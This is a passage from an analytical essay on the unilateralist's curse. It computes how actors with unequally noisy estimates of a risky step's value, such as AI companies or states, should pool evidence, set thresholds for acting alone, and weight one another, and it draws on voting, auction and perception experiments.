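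Even the best vote lets the harmful step through 2.3% of the time, about twice as often as the precision-weighted average, because a vote leaves out how strongly the evidence points either way. Suppose A's estimate is −0.1, only slightly against the step, and B's and C's are both +1. The pooled estimate is +0.16, which favours going ahead. In the weighted vote, A's "no" blocks the step, as it would if A's estimate were −3.

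### A pessimistic prior and the lone actor

Until now a lone actor's threshold has been zero, which is right if the prior has a mean of zero. But suppose steps of this kind are usually somewhat harmful, and the prior has a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1. By the formula for M, an actor with estimate x and precision p should then believe that the step's value is

(−0.5 + px)/(1 + p).

This is positive only if x is greater than 0.5/p, which is half the actor's variance. A should therefore require an estimate above +0.125 before taking the step, B above +0.5 and C above +2. If C's tests give an estimate of +1.5, C should conclude that the step's value is −0.1 and hold back, because its tests are too noisy for that estimate to outweigh the prior.

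These thresholds apply even if nobody else could take the step, so they are separate from the extra caution that the unilateralist's curse requires. When V = −1, they cut the chance of wrongly going ahead from 31% to 7% for C, from 16% to 7% for B, and from 2.3% to 1.2% for A, the least noisy actor. If all three can act alone, the harmful step happens 14% of the time instead of 43%. But when V = +1, C now misses the good step 69% of the time, because its evidence is rarely strong enough to overcome the prior.

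Pooling reduces both kinds of error. The combined evidence has a precision of 5.25, so the weighted average of the three estimates only needs to be above 0.5/5.25, or about +0.1. The harmful step then goes ahead 0.6% of the time, and the group misses the good step 1.9% of the time.

### Counting the prior once

So far the actors have reported what their own evidence shows and applied the prior afterwards. In practice, an actor that has thought carefully about a step will probably report its conclusion, which already includes the prior. If three actors do this and the group averages their conclusions as though they were separate pieces of evidence, it counts the prior three times.

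Suppose the prior again has mean −0.5 and variance 1, and the actors' own evidence gives +0.2 for A, +0.3 for B and +0.4 for C. After accounting for the prior, they reach these conclusions.

| Actor | Evidence alone | Precision of evidence | Conclusion | Precision of conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +0.2 | 4 | +0.06 | 5 |
| B | +0.3 | 1 | −0.10 | 2 |
| C | +0.4 | 0.25 | −0.32 | 1.25 |

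If the group weights the conclusions by their precisions, it gets

(5 × 0.06 − 2 × 0.10 − 1.25 × 0.32)/8.25 = −0.3/8.25 = −0.04,

and holds back. But each conclusion contains the prior, which has a precision of 1 and adds −0.5 to the numerator. The group should keep one copy and remove the other two. Removing them adds 1 to the numerator and takes 2 off the total precision, so the pooled estimate is

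(−0.3 + 1)/(8.25 − 2) = +0.11,

and the step should go ahead. B and C were each right to conclude that their own evidence was too weak to overcome the prior, but the three sets of evidence together are strong enough. For N actors, the general correction is

pooled estimate = (sum of precision × conclusion − (N − 1)p₀m) / (sum of precisions − (N − 1)p₀),

where the precisions are those of the conclusions. Koliander and colleagues derive a rule for combining entire probability distributions. When the errors are independent, their rule multiplies the actors' distributions together and divides by the prior N − 1 times, which amounts to the same correction.

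Overcounting the prior blocks a good step in this example, but it would let harmful steps through if the prior were optimistic. If we reverse every sign in the example, the prior mean is +0.5 and all three actors have evidence against the step. The uncorrected average is then +0.04, so the group goes ahead, although the correct estimate is −0.11.

The same problem arises when actors report probabilities. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, consider two calibrated reports that rest on independent evidence and a common prior probability π. Multiplying the odds of the two reports counts the prior odds twice, so the correct result is

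combined odds = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π,

where o₁ and o₂ are the odds that the two sources report. If the prior is 30% and both sources still report 30% after their tests, their evidence tells us nothing new, and the answer should be 30%. Multiplying the odds without the correction gives 15.5%. (Tammet and colleagues describe the uncorrected result at this prior as too high, but their formula makes it too low.) The same formula gives the 8.7% in the earlier example of two laboratories that both started at 1%.

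To make this correction, the group has to know the prior. It can ask each actor to report only what its own evidence shows, or to state its prior along with its conclusion. With a prior mean of −0.5 and a variance of 1, C's conclusion of −0.32 converts back to (1.25 × (−0.32) + 0.5)/0.25 = +0.4, the estimate from its evidence alone. If the actors started from different priors, the group should remove each actor's prior from its report, combine the remaining evidence, and then apply one prior they can all accept.

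## Who should hold back when estimates cannot be shared

Pooling requires actors to reveal their estimates, and even voting requires them to agree to a vote. Rival states may refuse both, and a laboratory may be unable to explain its estimate without describing the danger behind it. Suppose B and C cannot communicate and either can take the step alone. Each knows its own estimate and how noisy both estimates are. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1.

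C's estimate is +1.5. After allowing for the prior, C expects the step to be worth +0.3, so if C were the only actor, it should go ahead. But if B acts, the step happens whatever C does. C's choice therefore matters only if B holds back, which B does when its estimate is negative. When C's estimate is +1.5 and B's is negative, B's estimate averages −0.97. B's estimate is four times as precise as C's, so the two together imply a value of −0.26, and C should hold back.

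B can reason about C in the same way and reach the opposite answer. If B's estimate is +0.5 and C's is negative, C's estimate averages −1.6 but has only a quarter of B's weight. Together the two estimates imply a value of +0.04, so B should still act. Both actors are judging what the step is worth in the cases where their own choice is decisive.

### A separate threshold for each actor

These calculations assume that the other actor goes ahead on any positive estimate. If both actors reason from being decisive, both thresholds move, and each depends on the other. Actor i's threshold, t_i, has to satisfy

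E[V | x_i = t_i, and every other estimate is below its own threshold] = 0,

where E[V | ...] is the expected value of the step given the facts after the bar. All the actors want the same outcome, so the thresholds that serve the group best satisfy this condition for every actor at once. Bostrom and colleagues solve it only for equal noise, where two Bs get a threshold of 0.54 each. The thresholds for unequal noise below are new arithmetic from the same condition.

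With two actors and normal errors, the condition turns into a pair of equations. Call the actors i and j, with standard deviations σ_i and σ_j. When actor i's estimate is exactly t_i, it believes that V has

mean m_i = t_i/(1 + σ_i²) and variance v_i = σ_i²/(1 + σ_i²).

It doesn't know j's estimate, but expects it to be centred on m_i with standard deviation s_i = √(v_i + σ_j²), because j's estimate is V plus j's own error. Now suppose that j's estimate is below t_j. This is bad news about V, and it lowers i's expectation by

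(v_i/s_i) × φ(z_i)/Φ(z_i), with z_i = (t_j − m_i)/s_i.

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of its area to the left of z. At the threshold, the bad news exactly cancels m_i, which gives

t_i = (σ_i²/s_i) × φ(z_i)/Φ(z_i).

The equation for j is the same with the labels swapped. We can solve the pair by starting both thresholds at zero and letting each actor respond to the other in turn. If B's threshold is 0, C's best reply is 3.42, and B's best reply to that is about 0.06. C then lowers its threshold slightly, and the thresholds settle at 0.06 for B and 3.28 for C.

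C's estimate exceeds 3.28 only about 7% of the time, and in most of those cases B acts too. About 2% of the time, C's choice leads to a step that B would not have taken.

C's threshold is so high because its estimate is less precise than B's. When C's estimate is 3.28 and B's is below 0.06, B's averages −0.82. C's estimate has a quarter of the weight of B's, and a quarter of 3.28 is 0.82, so the two cancel. The gap between the thresholds is also self-reinforcing. B acts on almost any positive estimate, so if B holds back, its estimate was almost certainly negative. C nearly always holds back, so its inaction gives B almost no information and little reason to raise its own threshold.

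At 3.28, C still believes that the step is worth about +0.66, because it hasn't seen B's estimate, but it defers to B on whether to take the step.

An actor's threshold therefore depends on both its own evidence and who else could act. B's threshold is 0 if it is alone, 0.06 alongside C, 0.54 alongside another B, and 1.73 alongside A. A's threshold alongside B is 0.03.

If a step needs everyone's consent, the same reasoning applies with the signs reversed, so a noisy actor should rarely veto, just as it should rarely act alone. B should block the step if its estimate is below −0.06, and C only if its estimate is below −3.28.

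### What the thresholds achieve

The table gives the expected value of four rules when B shares the power to act with a second actor. A group that always knew V would get 0.399.

| Second actor's standard deviation | Best thresholds (B, other) | Both act on any positive estimate | Only B may act | Both use the best thresholds | Both share estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.54, 0.54 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.308 | 0.326 |
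| 1.5 | 0.18, 1.67 | 0.252 | 0.282 | 0.290 | 0.307 |
| 2 (C) | 0.06, 3.28 | 0.230 | 0.282 | 0.284 | 0.297 |

Two actors as reliable as B who each follow their own estimates do exactly as well as B alone. They take more harmful steps but miss fewer good ones, and with this prior the two effects cancel. The effects no longer cancel when the second actor is C, whose estimates are noisier than B's. Giving C the power to act lowers the expected value from 0.282 to 0.230. If V is −1, the harmful step goes ahead 42% of the time when B and C each follow their own estimates, and 16% of the time when B acts alone.

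C's evidence is still useful. Sharing estimates raises the expected value from 0.282 to 0.297. Without sharing, the best thresholds raise it only to 0.284, which is 13% of that gain. For two Bs, the best thresholds achieve 59% of the gain from sharing. They achieve less with C because C can contribute only by acting or not acting, and it should hardly ever act. With a pooled estimate, C's evidence can also keep B from taking a harmful step, which C cannot do by holding back.

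When actors cannot communicate and one is clearly the most precise, a crude rule in which that actor follows its own estimate and the rest do nothing is nearly optimal. With A, B and C, the expected value is 0.239 if all three act naively, 0.357 if only A may act and 0.366 if they share everything. Even perfect thresholds for B and C could add at most 0.009 to what A achieves alone.

The crude rule partly answers a doubt that Bostrom and colleagues raise about their own method. They think that people can seldom do such calculations, and that the value of a real step rarely comes as a number that actors can compare. The rule requires no calculation from B or C, who only need to know who is most precise. Like a rule that the tallest member decides, it gives the decision to one actor, but precision is a better reason than height for choosing that actor. The rule works less well when the actors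 are nearly equal. With two Bs, it gives up the whole difference between 0.282 and 0.308.

### Voters who know less than others

Political scientists have studied the same reasoning in elections. *The Swing Voter's Curse* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1995) tries to explain why people already at the polls leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, although the amendment came first on the ballot.

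In their leading example, voters choose between the status quo and an alternative that is better only if its cost is low. Everyone wants the better option. At least one voter knows the cost, while the uninformed voters think there is a 90% chance that it is high, which favors the status quo. If all the uninformed voters choose the status quo, one of their votes can change the result only if somebody has voted for the alternative. Only informed voters do that, and only when the cost is low. So an uninformed vote for the status quo can change the result only when the alternative is better.

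They can't all switch to the alternative either, since it is probably worse. They do best to abstain. If all the other uninformed voters abstain, an uninformed voter can affect the result only when there is exactly one informed voter, and only by voting against that person. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove more generally that a nonpartisan, uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for one candidate and voting for the other does strictly better by abstaining, even though voting is no burden. If voters behave this way, large elections almost always choose the candidate a fully informed electorate would choose.

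Unlike these voters, C has some evidence. *Aggregating Information by Voting* finds that many voters with some evidence should still ignore it and abstain, because their better-informed peers are more likely to vote for the right policy. C's threshold of 3.28 is based on the same reasoning, except that very strong evidence can still justify action.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, tested whether people behave like this with 56 Princeton students, who voted in groups of seven over 30 rounds. In each round, the computer screen showed the balls from one of two jars with their colors hidden. Each jar held six white balls and two colored ones, which were red in one jar and yellow in the other. Each student privately uncovered one ball. A red or yellow ball identified the jar, but a white one gave no information, so each student had a one-in-four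 chance of learning which jar it was. The students then voted for a jar or abstained. Everyone in the group earned 80 cents if the majority was right and 5 cents otherwise.

The informed students voted correctly every time. When the jars were equally likely, the uninformed students abstained 91% of the time, as the theory predicts, but people with no reason to prefer either jar might abstain anyway. Odds of 5 to 4 in favour of the first jar gave a sharper test, because someone who ignored the other voters would choose the likelier jar, while the theory still predicted that every uninformed student would abstain. The uninformed students abstained 73% of the time and voted for the likelier jar 20% of the time.

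Those votes made groups less accurate. A group with exactly one informed student would always have been right if the others had abstained. Instead, such groups chose correctly 87.5% of the time at even odds and only 75% of the time at 5 to 4. Even a slight reason to favour one jar could lead uninformed students to outvote or tie with the one person who knew the answer.

The experiment also included rounds in which the computer cast two or four votes for the first jar whatever the truth. At even odds, uninformed students voted for the second jar 43% of the time against two such votes and 77% against four, close to the predicted 36% and 76%. They were cancelling the biased votes so that the informed students could decide. Battaglini and colleagues take this as strong evidence that people reason strategically. But this remedy isn't available when each actor can take a risky step alone, because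 holding back does not cancel another actor's decision to go ahead.

The laboratory conditions also made it unusually easy to defer. A student with a white ball knew for certain that it was worthless as evidence, and had ten rounds under each set of conditions in which to learn. An AI company with a noisy estimate has test results, staff who believe in them and perhaps one chance to get the decision right. If a 5 to 4 lean made some students vote, C may find it much harder to ignore an estimate of +1.5.

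### Bidders who know less than others

Firms have faced a similar problem in auctions. In *Competitive bidding and proprietary information*, Engelbrecht-Wiggans, Milgrom and Weber (1983) analysed a sealed-bid auction in which one bidder knows more about the prize than the others do. In equilibrium, the less informed bidders have an expected profit of zero.

*First-Price Auctions with General Information Structures* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2018) gives an example in which a prize is worth the same to two bidders, and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. One bidder knows the value and bids half of it. The other knows nothing and bids a random amount between 0 and 0.5. If the uninformed bidder offers 0.3, it wins only when the informed bidder offers less, so the prize must be worth less than 0.6. Such prizes are worth 0.3 on average, so the uninformed bidder breaks even,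 as it would with any other bid in the range. The informed bidder makes an average profit of one sixth.

The uninformed bidder in the auction still bids occasionally. If it never did, the informed bidder could win every prize with a token offer, and an uninformed bidder could then make money by offering slightly more. The threat of an uninformed bid persists because the bidders are rivals. B and C, however, have the same goal, so C has no reason to compete with B.

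Hendricks and Porter (1988), in *An Empirical Study of an Auction with Asymmetric Information*, compared the theory with sales of offshore oil and gas leases. Between 1959 and 1969, the American government auctioned tracts off Louisiana and Texas next to tracts where firms had already found deposits. The firms that owned the neighbouring tracts had drilled there, while their competitors had to rely on seismic surveys and whatever production they could observe from outside. Across 114 tracts, the neighbours' bids predicted a tract's profitability well, and the other firms' bids added no statistically significant information beyond them.

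At least one neighbour bid on 83% of the tracts, and at least one outsider on 68%. Neighbours won 62% of the tracts they bid on. Hendricks, Porter and Wilson (1994), in *Auctions for Oil and Gas Leases with an Informed Bidder*, estimate that the average return on a neighbour's winning bid was roughly 180% of the bid, while outsiders roughly broke even.

The outsiders' average combines profits on the tracts they won against a neighbour's bid with losses on the 19 tracts for which no neighbour had bid. The neighbours had drilled next door, so their decision not to bid was a bad sign, just as it is a bad sign for C if B holds back. Nineteen tracts is a small sample, but the losses were statistically significant and the theory had predicted them.

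The outsiders may still have bid sensibly despite these losses, because they could also win good tracts by outbidding a neighbour, and the profits on those made up for the rest. C has no such compensation, because B takes the step whenever B judges it to be good, and C then adds nothing by acting as well. C makes a difference only in the cases that correspond to the 19 tracts, so it should be much more reluctant to act than an oil company in the same position.

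### What each actor has to know

The forum argument that rational unilateralists escape much of the curse depends on each actor reasoning as if their own choice decides the outcome. When actors with equally accurate signals randomise on this basis, the chance of a harmful step levels off as the group grows, instead of approaching certainty. By the argument's formulas, it levels off at 56% if signals are right 60% of the time, 42% if they are right 75% of the time, and 24% if they are right 90% of the time. These results are better than those of naive action, but still poor.

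The problem is easier to solve when some actors are known to be more accurate than others. Suppose fourteen actors have signals that are right 75% of the time, a fifteenth has one that is right 90% of the time, and everyone knows which actor that is. If the best-informed actor holds back, its signal was "bad", which makes the odds 9 to 1 against the step. A "good" signal for one of the others improves the odds only threefold, to 3 to 1 against, so all fourteen should hold back whatever their own signals. The best-informed actor can then follow its signal. A harmful step then goes ahead 10% of the time, compared with 43% when all fifteen have 75% signals and randomise.

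Part of this improvement comes from the division of roles rather than the better signal. If the best actor were right only 76% of the time, the same division would still work, and the harmful step would go ahead 24% of the time. When actors know who is more accurate, by however small a margin, they can settle who should act without communicating.

The calculation by Bostrom and colleagues assumes a shared prior, independent errors and a known number of actors. It also requires every actor to know how noisy the estimates are and that the others are using the same strategy. When the noise is unequal, this knowledge matters most for C, the actor with the worst evidence about the step, because avoiding the curse depends almost entirely on whether C adjusts its threshold. If C adjusts while B naively acts on any positive estimate, the expected value is 0.284, the same to three decimal places as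 when both adjust. If B adjusts and C acts naively, it is only 0.235, barely above the 0.230 when neither adjusts.

C must also be sure that B is really considering the step. B may hold back because it has judged the step harmful, or because it lacks the means to take it, or because it hasn't looked at the question. Only in the first case does its inaction count as evidence. If B acts on any positive estimate and C is certain that B is able to act and has examined the step, C's threshold is 3.4. If C is 90% sure, its threshold falls to about 2.4, and if C is 50% sure, to about 0.8. (In the remaining cases, C takes B's inaction to mean nothing.)

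C can lose much of the expected value by deferring to B when B is absent. If C acts alone on any positive estimate, it achieves an expected value of 0.178. If it waits for an estimate above 3.28, it achieves 0.061. Before Thomas Austin released his rabbits, he couldn't easily have told how many other people had considered doing the same and decided against it. A company that sees no competitor releasing a particular kind of AI system faces the same uncertainty, since its competitors may have found the system too dangerous or may not have built it yet.

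Actors can supply much of this information without revealing their estimates. B could announce that it is able to take the step, that it has finished its assessment and how extensive its tests were, while keeping the results secret. *The value of information in a sealed-bid auction* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) found that an informed bidder gains more from gathering extra information if its rivals know it has done so. The argument is simpler when actors share a goal, because C can defer to B's better tests only if it knows about them. C must still decide whether to believe B's account of its own precision, and B and C may each be convinced that the other's estimate is the noisy one.

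## When actors misjudge who is more precise

Suppose that B and C cannot share their estimates and each is convinced that the other's is the noisy one. B is right and sets its threshold for acting at 0.06. C uses the same threshold but should use 3.28. If V = −1, the harmful step goes ahead 40% of the time, compared with 16% when both use the right thresholds and 42% when neither adjusts. If B and C each believe that the other is more precise, both set their thresholds at 3.28. When V = +1, they miss the good step 86% of the time, compared with 15% with the right thresholds.

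Actors that pool their estimates can afford larger mistakes about precision, as long as they all use the same weights.

### How wrong two weights can be

Let the better of two actors have variance s² and the other ks². The ideal weight on the better actor is w* = k/(1 + k). If the group gives it a weight of w instead, the mean squared error of the pooled estimate is

s²k/(1 + k) + s²(1 + k)(w − w*)².

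The first term is the error that remains even with ideal weights. The second is the error added by using the wrong weight, and it depends only on how far w is from w*. A simple average uses a weight of one half, so weighting is more accurate exactly when w is closer to w* than one half is.

If the true variance ratio k is 2, the ideal weight on the more precise estimate is two thirds, and any weight between one half and five sixths beats the equal-weight average. A group will choose a weight in that range if it believes the ratio is between 1 and 5. For any k between 1 and 3, weighting beats the average if the believed ratio is above 1 and below (3k − 1)/(3 − k).

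| True variance ratio | Ideal weight on the better actor | Believed ratios that beat a simple average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 55% | 1 to 1.4 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 67% | 1 to 5 |
| 2.5 | 71% | 1 to 13 |
| 3 or more | 75% or more | anything above 1 |

If one actor is at least three times as precise as the other, weighting by an overestimate of that ratio never does worse than a simple average, because even ignoring the less precise actor completely is at least as good as averaging. Getting the ranking backwards always does worse than a simple average, because it gives the less precise actor more than half the weight.

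Reversing the ranking also loses a lot of accuracy. If the group gives a weight of the right size to the wrong actor, the weights are twice as far from the ideal as a simple average would be. The loss is proportional to the square of this distance, so the group loses three times as much, relative to the average, as it would have gained by being right. It should therefore choose the full ideal weight over a simple average only if it is more than 75% sure who is more precise. If it is less sure, it can use a smaller weight. B's ideal weight alongside C is 80%, and it would be 20% if their precisions were swapped. A group that is 75% sure that B is more precise should give B a weight of 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%.

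*The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* (Bednarik and Schultze, 2015) analyses a person who combines their own initial estimate with an adviser's, using a variance ratio that is wrong by some factor. If the person overrates their own relative precision threefold, then by the paper's formulas weighting is less accurate than a simple average unless the person is more than 2.15 times as precise as the adviser, or the adviser is more than three times as precise as the person. In the second case, the person recognises that the adviser is more precise but still gives the advice too little weight, and would do better to adopt it outright.

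Bednarik and Schultze also consider a mixed strategy, in which people average the two estimates until one seems three times as precise as the other, and then use only that one. This would be sensible if people judged the ratio correctly. When they misjudge it, weighting does better in a wide range of cases, because it always leaves some weight on the other estimate. Yet in four experiments by other researchers that Bednarik and Schultze cite, people picked one estimate about half the time and averaged about a fifth of the time, which leaves roughly 30% for weighting.

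This is encouraging only for pairs, who have a single ratio to judge. Bednarik and Schultze note that errors in the weights accumulate in larger groups, and that in practice unequal weights have usually done worse than a simple average.

### Groups of three or more

For a group of any size, the extra error from wrong weights is the sum of each actor's variance times the square of the mistake in its weight. C's variance is sixteen times A's, so a mistake in C's weight adds sixteen times as much error as an equal mistake in A's. A simple average gives C a weight of 33% instead of 5%, which accounts for 83% of the average's extra error.

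*Modeling individual expertise in group judgments* proves two theorems about how far the weights can be from the correct ones. Under one theorem, unequal weights beat a simple average if they never favour the wrong member of any pair and never exaggerate the ratio between two members' weights. For example, suppose A should have four times B's weight, and B four times C's. If the group makes each ratio 2 instead, its weights still meet both conditions.

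The other theorem allows some errors in the ranking. Unequal weights are also more accurate than equal weights if each member's weight lies between an equal share and its ideal weight. For example, A could have 50%, B 20% and C 30%, which wrongly ranks C above B. The group still does better than with equal weights, mostly because C's share has fallen from 33% to 30%, and C's errors do the most harm to its accuracy.

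| Weights on A, B and C | Harmful step (V = −1) goes ahead |
| --- | --- |
| 76%, 19%, 5% (ideal) | 1.1% |
| 57%, 29%, 14% (right order, ratios too small) | 2.2% |
| 50%, 20%, 30% (B and C in the wrong order) | 7.1% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% (simple average) | 9.5% |
| 44%, 11%, 44% (C mistaken for A's equal) | 14% |

The paper also asks what happens when members know their own precision but misjudge everyone else's. Each member compares itself with a typical colleague, whose variance they all take to be b². It then claims the weight it would deserve in a group of such colleagues,

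b²/(b² + (N − 1)σ_i²),

and the group scales the claims so that they add up to 1. The result always beats a simple average, and it gets better the more precise the members believe their colleagues to be, even if they overrate them. If A, B and C all think that a typical colleague is as precise as A, the harmful step goes ahead 1.2% of the time. The figure is 1.7% if they think a colleague is as precise as B, and 3.5% if they think a colleague is as precise as C.

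Overrating colleagues helps because an actor that thinks its colleagues are precise claims a large share of the weight only if it is very precise itself. The claims therefore differ widely, as they should. When actors underrate their colleagues, they all claim nearly the whole weight, and scaling the claims to sum to one makes the weights almost equal.

But the theorem assumes that all members agree on how precise a typical colleague is and judge their own precision correctly. Suppose they think a typical colleague is as precise as B, and C wrongly believes it is as precise as A. The weights for A, B and C become 40%, 20% and 40%, and the harmful step goes ahead 12% of the time, more often than with a simple average.

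### When each actor uses its own weights

So far the group has acted on one pooled estimate. But two actors who share everything they know can still end up with different pooled estimates if each gives its own evidence too much weight.

If two Bs each believe that the other's variance is four times their own, each puts 80% of the weight on its own estimate and 20% on the other's. When V = −1, each has an 11% chance of getting a positive combined estimate. Since either can act alone, the harmful step goes ahead about 19% of the time. The chance would be 29% if they shared nothing and 8% if they used equal weights, which are correct here.

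Sharing removes the unilateralist's curse only if it leaves the actors with the same estimate. Otherwise the actor with the highest estimate still decides. If ten Bs each give their own estimate 80% of the weight and divide the rest equally among the others, the harmful step goes ahead 64% of the time. That is not much better than the 82% without sharing, and correct weights would reduce it to less than 0.1%. If the two Bs used Bednarik and Schultze's mixed strategy, they would ignore each other completely, because each believes the ratio is 4, which is above the cutoff of 3. The harmful step would then go ahead 29% of the time, the same as without sharing.

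The two Bs can fix this without agreeing on who is more precise. Each can keep its own revised estimate as its belief but act on the simple average of the two. Their biases in weighting then cancel, so that average equals the simple average of the original estimates, and the probability of the harmful step is 8% again.

Actors may be least willing to average their estimates when averaging would help most. Minson and two co-authors (2011) point out that averaging helps most when two people's estimates are far apart, because the truth is then more likely to lie between them. But the more people disagree, the more inclined they are to blame the other person's bias or error. If two actors are equally noisy, the size of the gap between their estimates is no evidence about whose error caused it.

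### Pairs who go by confidence

When people don't know the variances of each other's estimates, they often rely on how confident the other person sounds. *Optimally interacting minds* (Bahrami, Olsen et al., 2010) tested how well this works in four experiments with pairs of people. Each person saw two very brief displays, each with six striped patches, and privately chose the display in which one patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. If the two disagreed, they talked until they reached a joint decision.

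The researchers measured each person's sensitivity, which is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of that person's errors. In the first experiment, partners in the 15 pairs had fairly similar sensitivities, and the pairs did significantly better than their better member did alone.

In the second experiment, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly degraded the images shown to one or both partners on some trials. When both partners had equally good or equally bad images, the pairs again beat their better member. When only one partner had bad images, the pairs showed no reliable gain on average, and most did worse than their better member if one partner was less than about 40% as sensitive as the other.

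Bahrami and colleagues attribute this to what partners tell each other. If partners could convey both what they saw and how reliable it was, working together would never hurt. But the results fit a model in which each partner conveys only confidence, defined as the strength of the impression divided by its noise. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* also points out that a listener who hears only this ratio cannot recover the strength and the noise separately.

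Suppose A's estimate is −0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and C's is +2 with a standard deviation of 2. Each estimate is one standard deviation from zero, so A and C are equally confident in opposite directions. If they compare only their confidence, they tie. If they also share their standard deviations, they can give A's more precise estimate more weight. The pooled estimate is then −0.35, so they should hold back.

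Adding up confidence amounts to weighting each estimate by one divided by its standard deviation, instead of one divided by its variance, which would be ideal. These weights are still closer to ideal than equal weights, so the pair does better than a simple average. But the pair's sensitivity is the sum of the two members' sensitivities divided by √2, so the pair does worse than its better member alone if the

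other member's sensitivity is less than √2 − 1, or 41%, of the better member's. This happens when one member's variance is more than about 5.8 times the other's, compared with 3 times for a simple average. A and B are within this limit, and together they would let the harmful step go ahead 1.7% of the time, compared with 2.3% for A alone. A and C are outside it and would let the step go ahead 3.9% of the time.

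According to *The role of metacognition in human social interactions*, the loss also occurred when the same partner always had the bad images, so it does not depend on the partners being unable to guess who has them. The loss disappeared when the experimenters gave the pairs a non-verbal scale for reporting confidence, although pairs of similar ability gained less with the scale than by talking freely.

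Two further experiments by Bahrami and colleagues tested discussion and feedback separately. Pairs did better than their better member when they could talk but never heard the correct answer, but not when they heard the answer after each trial and could not discuss their choices. This suggests that stated confidence can be useful even without a track record. However, people have a direct sense of how clearly they saw a patch, and an AI company has nothing comparable for the risk of a new system. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* describes later experiments in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it was misleading, and did worse than individuals.

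### Treating unequal partners as equals

Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues studied how much weight people give each other's opinions in *Equality bias impairs collective decision-making across cultures* (2015). They put 98 men from Denmark, Iran and China into pairs, and each pair did a similar visual task 256 times (Medical Xpress, *Assumptions of equality lead to poorer group decisions*, 2015). When two partners disagreed, one of them, chosen at random, made the joint decision after seeing both answers and how confident each man was.

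The better partner was right in about 70% of the disagreements. He should therefore have followed the other man about 30% of the time, but he did so more than 40% of the time. The worse partner should have followed the better one about 70% of the time and did so only about half the time. (These targets assume that confidence shows which disagreements are which. Someone who knew only the overall record would do best to follow the better partner every time.)

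The bias persisted when the researchers showed the men their running scores, when they secretly made the task harder for the weaker partner, and when they paid for correct answers. The bias did not differ significantly between the three countries. One possible reason for the bias is that people do not want sole responsibility for a joint decision. *Making better decisions in groups* adds that members of small groups tend to match each other's expressed confidence, which hides differences in ability.

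Weighting A and C equally is a serious mistake, because a simple average of the two lets the harmful step go ahead 17% of the time, seven times as often as A alone.

Telling everyone to trust themselves more would not help. *Oxytocin Effect on Collective Decision Making* describes an experiment in which testosterone made people give more weight to their own views. The better partners overcame their equality bias, but the worse partners also became more self-centred, and the pairs gained even less from working together.

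Whether partners decide privately before they negotiate may also matter. In *Social influence protects collective decision making from equality bias*, researchers again secretly degraded one partner's images. Partners who first decided privately gave the less reliable one too much weight, while partners who negotiated at once let the more reliable one dominate and did better. The usual advice is to collect independent estimates before any discussion so that one actor's error doesn't spread to the others, but this result suggests that doing so can lead a group to overweight its less reliable members. A group can collect private estimates and still avoid equal weights if it settles the weights beforehand.

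### Claiming more precision than one has

If weights depend on claimed precision, actors may exaggerate it. An actor has a reason to do so if it profits from the step or fears a catastrophe less than the others do. An actor that knows its own precision and wants only what is best for everyone has no such reason, because any weight but the right one would, in its own judgment, make the pooled estimate worse. An actor that overrates its own precision will exaggerate it without meaning to.

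In the earlier example with B at −1 and C at +3, the pooled estimate was −0.2 and both held back. C can make the estimate positive and reverse that decision by claiming a standard deviation just under 1.73 instead of 2. Nobody can disprove this small exaggeration from a single estimate.

An actor whose estimate matches the pooled one gains nothing by overstating its precision. The further its estimate is from the others', the more it can move the result by exaggerating, so actors with extreme estimates gain the most. These actors are often the least precise. If C alone claims to be as precise as A, the harmful step goes ahead 14% of the time instead of 1.1%.

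A and B can respond by overstating their own precision. If everyone ends up claiming the highest precision the group will believe, the weights are equal and the claims serve no purpose. The group would then do better to take a majority vote, which doesn't require such claims.

The group could also reduce the effect of claimed precision by weighting each estimate by one over its claimed standard deviation instead of one over its claimed variance. This does little harm when claims are honest, since the harmful step goes ahead 2.2% of the time. But it hardly protects against a large lie. If C claims to be as precise as A, the harmful step still goes ahead 12% of the time. The group needs evidence of precision that others can check, such as the extent of an actor's tests or its record on earlier questions.

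### Committees whose members disagree about precision

Some groups have to vote without agreeing on who is more precise. *Non-Congruent Views about Signal Precision in Collective Decisions* (Addison, Fabrizi and Lippert, 2018) models voters who hold different views about how accurate everyone's information is and do not know that their views differ. In many cases, including the classic twelve-person jury, rules other than simple majority work well, and unanimity can clearly outperform simple majority.

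The reason is that voters consider when their own vote would be decisive. If a conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote to acquit matters only when the other eleven vote to convict. A juror who trusts the others' evidence may therefore vote to convict despite having seen signs of innocence, and if many jurors do this, their votes carry little information. In Addison and colleagues' model, voters go against their own information less often than in conventional models, so their votes are more informative.

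The same reluctance to trust others has the opposite effect when any actor can take a step alone, because it stops C from deferring to B. If B and C each follow their own estimates and either can act, the harmful step goes ahead 42% of the time and they miss the good step 5% of the time. If both must agree, the harmful step goes ahead 5% of the time and they miss the good step 42% of the time.

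## Estimating precision from records or from the estimates themselves

Suppose B and C have each estimated several quantities whose true values later became known. The average of each estimator's squared errors is an estimate of its variance, and its weight is one divided by that average. These weights don't rely on anyone's claims about precision, but they are rough when the records are short. C's true variance is four times B's, yet C will look more precise than B about 8% of the time after five such questions each, and 2% of the time after ten.

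### How long a record has to be

Graybill and Deal (1959) studied a version of this problem in which two sources each measure the same quantity several times. Each source's sample variance measures the scatter among its measurements. The Graybill-Deal estimator averages the two sources' means, weighting each mean by the source's number of measurements divided by its sample variance.

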